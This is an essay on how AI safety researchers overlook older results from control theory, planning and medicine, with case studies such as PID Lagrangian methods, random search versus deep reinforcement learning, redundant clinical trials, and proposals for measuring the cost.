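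For example, the heading-control robot from the section on inferring preferences is stable whenever k, the strength of its correction, is above 1. The best controller always has k above 2 if errors carry any weight, so the robot would still straighten out even if its motors delivered only half of the commanded correction. Engineers hoped that this tolerance was general. In 1978 John Doyle showed that a controller that has to estimate the state from noisy measurements has no guaranteed tolerance, and a tiny error in the model may make the system unstable. Perrier's two-layer example is a controller of this type.

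Recht concludes that lasting robustness comes more from years of simulation and pilot trials than from theorems. This view is closer to how AI companies say they work than to what Perrier wants, although Recht also mocks the AI habit of building first and patching bugs later.

If poor fit were the only reason older results go unused, AI safety researchers would use them wherever the assumptions hold. The experiments on side effects are a good test, because they took place in tiny grid worlds with a perfect simulator. Planning theory about reversible actions applied there, but the relative reachability and AUP papers don't cite it. Poor fit can explain why nobody computes a safe set for a chatbot, but it can't explain this omission.

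### Results that their own field did not promote

Newcomers can hardly be blamed for missing a result that its own field has forgotten. Weld and Etzioni called for further work in 1994, but in 2022 planners wrote that their field had overlooked incomplete goals. Obermayer and Muckler published their work on inverse optimal control in a NASA report about human operators, where few computer scientists would have looked.

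Control theory's results, by contrast, are public but hard to learn. Recht jokes that the field expects people to learn "non-self-adjoint operator theory" before they build anything. Vernade and colleagues, several of whom work in control, write that finding a Lyapunov function takes skill and experience that are scattered across a large literature, and that adaptive control alone has produced thousands of papers on the subject in three decades. An outsider who wants to know whether a learning robot is stable would struggle to tell which of those papers to read.

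If this explanation is right, results that were prominent in their own field should have reached AI safety. Altman's textbook did, but the shielding paper omits Ramadge and Wonham's supervisory control theory, which founded a branch of control.

Researchers in the older fields did try to publicize their work. Raji and Dobbe (2024) note in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* that groups from control and formal methods had begun to write about the safety of AI systems by 2016 to 2018, around the same time as "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". But Raji and Dobbe think both groups were looking for the missing knowledge in the wrong place.

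### Is the missing knowledge mathematical at all?

Raji and Dobbe compared three of the problems in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" with real failures. For safe exploration, they chose two fatal car crashes. One was in March 2018, when a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software had failed to identify her as a pedestrian, and the safety driver was looking at a phone. Uber could monitor its drivers, but managers rarely did, and US accident investigators blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture".

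In the other crash, in Florida in 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot did not distinguish a white truck from the sky. The driver could have overridden the system at any moment but did nothing. Investigators blamed overreliance on automation, which human factors specialists had been studying since at least the 1990s. Raji and Dobbe argue that in both cases the safety mechanism existed but the people around it failed to use it.

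IBM's Watson has been used as an example of the problem of supervising a system when checking it is expensive. A Texas cancer centre spent $62 million on Watson over five years. Privacy law kept it from using patient records, so it learned from guidelines and journal articles. A new drug changed the treatment of some lung cancers based on evidence from 55 patients, only four of whom had lung cancer, but Watson's recommendations didn't change.

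Raji and Dobbe conclude that researchers should study engineering practice, real accidents and the people a system affects, as well as what its designer intended. A few hand-picked cases can't establish how common such failures are, but in both crashes the car failed to recognise what it was about to hit, so a theorem about braking distance would not have saved the victim.

The division between mathematics and practice is less sharp than they imply. "The Off-Switch Game" assumes a person who always answers, but the Tesla driver did not. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe had already modelled a user who doesn't answer, after their own software assistants ran into the problem in 2000. So planning research, like human factors and accident investigation, had part of what the car makers needed.

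### Translating surveys and shared projects

Someone who knows the vocabulary of both fields can translate between them. Vernade and colleagues explained reinforcement learning and control to each other's researchers, and also combined the two in one method. They tested it on Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner that reinforcement-learning researchers use as a benchmark. A control engineer would see it as six joints, each behaving roughly like a damped spring with a disturbance. In the combined method, a learning algorithm decides how the cheetah should run, while an adaptive controller keeps each joint close to its intended motion. They report that the method performs well and keeps adapting when the joints' behaviour changes.

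Their tutorial is from August 2026, too recent to have changed anyone's habits. Earlier translations had mixed results. The shielding paper left out supervisory control, even though it came two years after the 2016 comparison of supervisory control and reactive synthesis. Automatic differentiation spread through machine learning largely because programmers built it into software libraries. Researchers can call a library function without learning new vocabulary, though they may never find out where the function came from.

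Shared projects have a stronger record. Galison's main example, summarised in *What can particle physicists count on?* (1999), is the wartime radar laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. At first its physicists and electrical engineers could hardly communicate. The physicists tried to work from the fundamental theory of electromagnetism and found radar circuits too complicated for it. The engineers' methods from telephones and radio failed at microwave frequencies. By the end of the war, the two groups had combined the physicists' concepts with the engineers' rules for putting circuits together into a new field, microwave physics.

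*Large-scale innovative projects as temporary trading zones* generalises from the same laboratory and argues that such projects practically force their members to create a common language. It is less certain that a peacetime research programme can do this, because the radar engineers shared a building and an urgent task, while most grant holders share only a funder. The US programme on safe learning systems brought many control and verification researchers into AI safety, but language-model researchers don't learn control theory just because a control group receives a grant. The yearly verification competition is more like the radar laboratory, because both fields test their tools on the same networks.

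### Reviewers from the older field

A journal that receives a paper on constrained learning could ask an operations researcher to review it. *Comments on "the return of information theory"* (2016) recommends this kind of expert review for all interdisciplinary work, after an article described a borrowed theory using terms that experts could not trace and formulas that could not be right. A suitable reviewer would have caught both problems immediately.

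Missing references are harder to spot than wrong formulas, because the reviewer has to remember a paper that the manuscript doesn't cite. The planning researchers who reviewed "Planning to Avoid Side Effects" were in the right field to notice such an omission, but they evidently did not insist that it cite Weld and Etzioni. Expert review also can't catch omissions in work that never goes to a journal.

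Public comments can also draw attention to related research. Under Casper's essay, one reader pointed to academic research on causal abstraction, closely related to a technique called causal scrubbing, that AI safety researchers did not seem to have engaged with. Another, who had just moved into interpretability, said they had spent the previous week reading the older literature on explainable AI. Two comments are only anecdotal evidence, but no editor had to find the right expert in advance to get them.

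### Language models as literature searchers

A language model can match ideas across vocabularies, which keyword search does badly. In the best-known demonstration, in October 2025, GPT-5 found existing papers that solved ten problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. One of the papers was about 20 years old. The problems were listed as open on a website run by Thomas Bloom, where "open" means only that he doesn't know of a solution. An OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved the problems, which Bloom called a dramatic misrepresentation.

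This was a success as literature search. Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney ran thousands of queries and found published solutions to 10 listed problems and partial progress on 11 more. Mathematicians who follow the site closely had missed them. The setting was favourable because an Erdős problem is a precise statement, so a reader can check whether a theorem settles it. It takes more judgement to tell whether a result on reversible plans answers a question about side effects.

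Earlier programs show how much the ranking of results matters. Swanson's work gave rise to a field, *literature-based discovery*, that tries to automate what he did. In 2004, *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* returned to his example with a program that ranked possible links with Raynaud's disease by the number of shared connections. The program put fish oil, the right answer, in 1,025th place, too far down the list for anyone to have read.

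Language models are biased towards highly cited papers when they suggest references. Andres Algaba and colleagues removed references from recent machine-learning papers and asked GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 to fill them in. The models' suggestions resembled the original references but were more highly cited, even after the researchers controlled for a paper's age and where it had appeared. In a larger study in 2025, GPT-4o suggested 274,951 references for 10,000 papers across many fields. It again favoured highly cited papers, and it chose more recent ones than the human authors had.

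Those models answered from memory, while GPT-5 searched the web for the Erdős problems and found obscure papers. The bias therefore has more to do with how people use a model than with what a model can find. A researcher who asks for "key papers on AI side effects" will probably get the famous recent ones. She would do better to describe the mathematics without the modern name, for instance by asking which fields have studied whether an agent can still reach every state it could reach before it acted.

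Search of this kind works well when fields use different vocabulary or when a field has forgotten its own results. It does less to change incentives, though it reduces the time researchers must spend looking. In the earlier example, cutting the search from two weeks to an hour makes it worthwhile even for a single group, since the expected saving is still 1.2 weeks. The researcher still has to suspect that an older result exists, read it closely enough to see whether its assumptions hold, and be willing to report that someone else found it first.

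## What overlooked work costs

The loss from overlooking an older result is the difference between what researchers achieved and what they would have achieved with it. Suppose a team spends 12 weeks deriving a stopping rule that control engineers already had. With the older work, they might have spent two weeks finding the right textbook and four weeks adapting the rule to their robot. The loss is then six weeks, not 12. If adapting the rule would have taken 11 weeks, using the older work would have taken 13 weeks in total, a week longer than deriving the rule again.

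Duplicated effort is the easiest loss to count. A team that never finds the older method may also settle for a weaker one, and so may everyone who builds on its work. The team may miss a warning and run into a failure that somebody described decades ago. Credit can also go to the wrong people, as when diabetes researchers cited Tai for the trapezoid rule.

In three cases from machine learning, researchers compared a common method with an older or simpler idea and reported numerical results. Only the first case is directly about safety, while the other two are about performance and computing.

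### A multiplier that overshoots

In 2017 Achiam and colleagues found that Lagrangian methods, which adjust the penalty weight on a constrained quantity during training, often let that quantity overshoot its limit. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) explained the overshoot by showing that the usual rule for updating this weight, called the multiplier, is what control engineers call *integral control*. In integral control, the correction depends on the sum of all past errors, and oscillation is a familiar fault when the controller is badly tuned.

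They replaced it with a *PID* rule, which adds a proportional and a derivative term to the integral one:

λ = max(0, K_P·Δ + K_I·I + K_D·D)

Here Δ is the current cost minus the limit, I is the running total of Δ (never allowed below zero), and D is the rise in cost since the last round, or zero if the cost fell. The designer chooses the three strengths K_P, K_I and K_D. When K_P and K_D are zero, the formula is the same as the old rule.

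Suppose the limit is 50, K_I is 0.01 and K_P is 0.02, and the cost falls by 10 each round. The table leaves out the derivative term, which is zero while the cost is falling.

| Cost | Integral term | Proportional term | Multiplier with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 70 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| 60 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 50 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |

Under the old rule, the multiplier peaks just as the cost falls to the limit, so it keeps pushing the cost down after this is no longer needed. With the proportional term, the multiplier starts high and is already falling by then. The derivative term acts even earlier. If the cost climbs from 30 to 40, this term adds 10·K_D to the multiplier, although the robot is still within the limit.

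Stooke and colleagues tested the rule in Safety Gym on robots ranging from a moving point to a four-legged machine with 12 joints. They measured total violations, the sum of all cost above the limit during training, and reported the improvement as curves, with no single percentage. In all four environments where they tried a wide range of settings, the proportional term reduced total violations whenever K_I was below 0.1. In one task for the four-legged robot, it gave combinations of high reward and few violations that the old rule did not reach at any setting they tried. Raising K_I alone also removed the oscillations, but the multiplier then swung between extremes and the robot earned less reward.

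John Platt and Alan Barr had pointed out in 1988 that such multipliers oscillate. A remedy had existed since 1969, when Magnus Hestenes and Michael Powell each published what is now called the *augmented Lagrangian method*, which adds a penalty on the square of the constraint violation. Stooke and colleagues cite all of this work and remark that their own proportional term appears to give the same benefit as the squared penalty.

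Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien (2025) compared the proportional-integral rule with a one-step version of the augmented Lagrangian method in *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise*. They proved that the two methods take the learner through exactly the same steps when a constraint requires a quantity to equal a target and the settings match. When a constraint sets an upper limit, as in safe reinforcement learning, the steps differ, but both methods settle at the same solutions under standard conditions. The proof assumes only one learning step for each change in the multiplier. PPO, the learning algorithm that Stooke and colleagues used, normally takes several, so the equivalence is only a guide to their experiments.

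Three years passed between Achiam and colleagues' report of overshooting and the new rule, and the damage was to simulated robots. On some tasks the delay may have done no harm. *Saute RL* (2022), which proposes a rival method based on enlarging the state, found no significant difference between the PID rule and an ordinary Lagrangian method, even after considerable tuning. When a simulated car had to reach a goal, the average cost during training was 13.72 with the PID rule, 16.65 with the ordinary method and 0.22 with the rival.

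### Random search against deep reinforcement learning

In 2018 it was a common belief that a robot learns from less experience by trying out different actions than by changing its policy's weights at random. Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, put this to the test. Their policy has no neural network. It multiplies the robot's sensor readings by a table of weights, M, to get the motor commands. In each round, the program picks N random changes δ to the weights, tries each one forwards and backwards, and moves M towards whatever earned more:

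M ← M + (α/N) Σ [r(M + νδₖ) − r(M − νδₖ)] δₖ

Here r is the reward from one run, ν is the size of the trial change and α is the step size. Mania and colleagues note that this basic method is at least 50 years old and that several communities have rediscovered it. They refined it by rescaling the steps and the sensor readings and by ignoring the least promising changes.

The table compares the best average rewards after equal amounts of simulated experience. SAC was a new deep reinforcement-learning method in 2018, and TRPO was an established one. Their scores are approximate because Mania and colleagues took them from published graphs.

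| Simulated robot | Steps of experience | Random search | SAC | TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2 million | 3,306 | 3,000 | 1,250 |
| Walker2d | 5 million | 4,205 | 3,500 | 800 |
| Half-Cheetah | 10 million | 5,024 | 11,500 | 1,800 |
| Ant | 10 million | 2,072 | 2,500 | 0 |

Random search also needed little computing. In half of its runs, a simulated humanoid learned to score 6,000 within 21 minutes on 48 processors. The fastest competing method, a more elaborate form of random search, took about 10 minutes on 1,440 processors. Mania and colleagues estimated that their method used at least 15 times less computing. This let them repeat each experiment with 100 random seeds, when three to six was usual. Training succeeded about 70 percent of the time on most tasks but only 20 percent of the time on Walker2d, so the Walker2d score in the table, an average over three seeds, overstates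 the method's typical performance.

They also found a weakness in how the field measured progress. The humanoid receives 5 points for every step it stays upright, so it can earn nearly 5,000 points by standing still for 1,000 steps. One earlier group had set its threshold for success at 2,500 points, which the humanoid could pass without walking.

Overlooking random search mostly impaired researchers' judgement. They were comparing elaborate methods with one another when this simple one would have shown which tasks were easy. But a researcher who had given up neural networks for random search would have done worse on Half-Cheetah, where SAC scored more than twice as much. *Exploration in Action Space* (2020) suggests why random search succeeded on these tasks. Trying random actions over a whole run amounts to searching in 6,000 dimensions, while changing the weights of a small linear policy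 means searching in only 17. That advantage shrinks as policies grow, and engineers have since trained real walking robots with deep reinforcement learning.

### Ordinary search against language-model planning

"Thought of Search", a 2024 paper by Michael Katz and colleagues, made a similar comparison for language models. Many planning methods at the time asked a model to propose and judge every step of a solution. Katz and colleagues instead asked it to write two short programs, one to list the possible next steps and one to recognise a solution, and then ran an ordinary search algorithm with them.

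One puzzle that Katz and colleagues studied gives four numbers and asks for a way to make 24 from them using basic arithmetic. There are at most 3,888 sequences of operations to try, which a laptop can check in a fraction of a second. Katz and colleagues solved every problem in four sets of puzzles with only a few calls to a language model. The other methods they examined needed hundreds of thousands of calls and solved a smaller share of the problems. Those methods also guaranteed neither that every answer they returned was correct nor that they would find an answer if one existed. Planning researchers expect both guarantees from a search algorithm.

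Overlooking the earlier work wasted computing and reduced accuracy, but it put nobody in danger. The waste is also easier to avoid now, because current models routinely write and run programs as part of a task. Ordinary search did better in the comparison because each puzzle has exact rules. When a model plans a conversation, no short program can tell whether it has succeeded.

### Where researchers have measured the loss

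Medical researchers have studied this problem on a much larger scale. A *meta-analysis* pools the trials of one treatment, so it shows which earlier trials each later one could have cited. Karen Robinson and Steven Goodman used 227 meta-analyses, covering 1,523 trials, in *A systematic examination of the citation of prior research* (2011). The median trial report cited 21 percent of the relevant earlier trials. Among the 1,101 trials with at least five earlier trials to cite, 46 percent cited one or none. The median number cited was two, no matter how many earlier trials existed. Robinson and Goodman could not tell why authors left trials out, and some authors may have used earlier results in planning without citing them.

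Trials of aprotinin, a drug that reduces bleeding in heart surgery, show how long researchers can keep repeating earlier work. By June 1992, 12 trials together had shown that the drug cut the odds of needing a blood transfusion by about three quarters. Researchers had published 52 more trials by 2002. The median report cited a fifth of the earlier trials.

Jia, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of redundant randomized clinical trials*, estimated the harm to patients, which citation counts do not measure. They examined trials of four standard treatments for a severe type of heart attack, and called a trial redundant if it was still recruiting patients a year after national guidelines had firmly recommended the treatment. By that test, 775 of 983 trials in mainland China were redundant, and none of the five in the United States were. The 18,819 patients who went without the treatment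 in redundant trials suffered an estimated 3,305 additional cardiac events, including 1,091 deaths.

Jia and colleagues could make this estimate because each trial had a treated group, which showed roughly what would have happened to the other patients if they had been treated. AI safety has no such group. Trials of one drug also address the same question with similar measures, whereas matching an old theorem to a new problem takes judgement. A redundant trial can kill patients, while a redundant derivation mostly wastes researchers' time unless it leads people to use a weaker method than the older one. Nobody has shown that the Chinese researchers were unaware of the guidelines, and they may have had other reasons to run the trials.

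The medical evidence is more telling because the researchers who ran these trials worked in the same field as their predecessors and used the same drug names, yet still left most of the earlier trials uncited. Different vocabulary therefore can't fully explain the neglect of earlier work in AI safety either.

Medical researchers have become better at citing earlier work. Jia, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Trends of Randomized Clinical Trials Citing Prior Systematic Reviews, 2007-2021*, examined 4,003 trials that each had at least one systematic review of earlier trials available to cite. The share that cited one rose from 35.5 percent in 2007 and 2008 to 71.8 percent in 2020 and 2021. After adjustment for other factors, trials in journals that explicitly required such a citation were no more likely to include one, perhaps because the journals did not enforce the rule.

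### When working independently pays

Researchers can read older work without seeing how it applies. Stooke and colleagues cited the augmented Lagrangian method and compared its equations with their own, but a separate paper established the equivalence only five years later. A team that worked out every such connection before publishing would publish very little.

The separate route also produced a more convenient rule. The augmented Lagrangian method changes the objective that the learner optimises, while the PID rule changes only the multiplier, so engineers can easily add it to an existing training program. Once Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien had connected the two, the PID rule gained proofs of convergence near a solution, and its users could borrow established schedules for setting the strength of the penalty. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien also warn that too large a proportional term can slow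 learning, a problem already known from the squared penalty. An earlier translation would have provided the proofs sooner, but it might not have led to the PID rule.

Independent confirmation is valuable when a result is in doubt. It added little to the evidence on heart attacks, where all 775 redundant trials concluded that the treatment worked and the 2019 Chinese guideline cited none of them.

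Earlier work can also be wrong, or right about too narrow a question. In *The aprotinin saga and the risks of conducting meta-analyses*, Rosén (2009) accepts that the later aprotinin trials were probably unnecessary as tests of blood loss. But a large trial published in 2008 found about 50 percent more deaths with aprotinin than with two alternative drugs, and the manufacturer withdrew aprotinin. Pooled results from the small trials had not shown this danger, and Rosén thinks regulators trusted them too much. More trials like these would not have helped much, because most had fewer than 100 patients and few set out to study deaths.

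Only 7 of 44 later reports cited the largest of the early aprotinin studies, which had 1,784 patients. The low count may not show neglect. Rosén objected that the study was not a randomised trial, and its senior author later agreed that it did not meet modern standards for one. David Henry, who led the meta-analysis under criticism, replied alongside Rosén's article that leaving the study out did not change the overall estimate of deaths.

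*Intraoperative Hemostatic Agents in Thoracic Aortic Surgery* notes that experts still disagree about whether the withdrawal of aprotinin was right. Henry's updated analysis found more deaths with aprotinin than with the alternatives but not more than with a placebo. Surgeons have since started using the drug again, and *Aprotinin in high-risk isolated coronary artery bypass graft patients* reports no significant difference in deaths, though in a small group.

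Reinforcement learning has a milder example. The belief that random search is inefficient came from the field's own literature, so reading more of it would have strengthened the belief. Mania and colleagues overturned it with an experiment.

### Estimating the cost in AI safety

No published study appears to have estimated what overlooking earlier work has cost AI safety, and medicine offers no ready-made method for doing so. In *Several methods for assessing research waste in reviews with a systematic search*, Rosengaard, Andersen and colleagues (2024) mention estimates that up to 85 percent of biomedical research is wasted, but say it is uncertain how researchers assess avoidable waste in particular kinds of study.

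One approach would be to rerun old experiments. Specialists in control, planning and verification would read descriptions of problems from AI safety papers, with the solutions removed, and name the best method available when each paper appeared. As in the heart-attack study, a method would count as available only after a fixed period, say two years after it appeared in a textbook. Engineers would then run the chosen method on the paper's benchmark, with as much tuning as the original method received. For Safety Gym, they could repeat the 2019 experiments with the augmented Lagrangian method and compare rewards and total violations. The specialists must choose before anyone sees the results, and the study must report failures too, so that it doesn't include only the old methods that hindsight has shown to work.

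Reruns can measure the loss from weaker methods, but not the time a search would have taken. A randomised trial could account for both. Suppose a funder has 60 new projects, as Britain's AI Security Institute did in its first round. Half the teams, chosen at random, would spend their first two weeks with a specialist who searches the older literature for them. The others would spend those two weeks as they liked. After a year, judges who did not know which teams had help would check how many had reached the goals in their proposals, and whether any had run into a failure already described in print.

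A trial of this size could detect only a large effect. If 20 percent of teams without help and 50 percent of teams with help reached their goals, the trial would have about a 70 percent chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Teams also talk to each other, so some of the specialists' advice would reach the comparison group and make the benefit look smaller than it was. One year is also too short to see the largest possible loss, which would come from a safety method going into wide use with a flaw that another field had already found.
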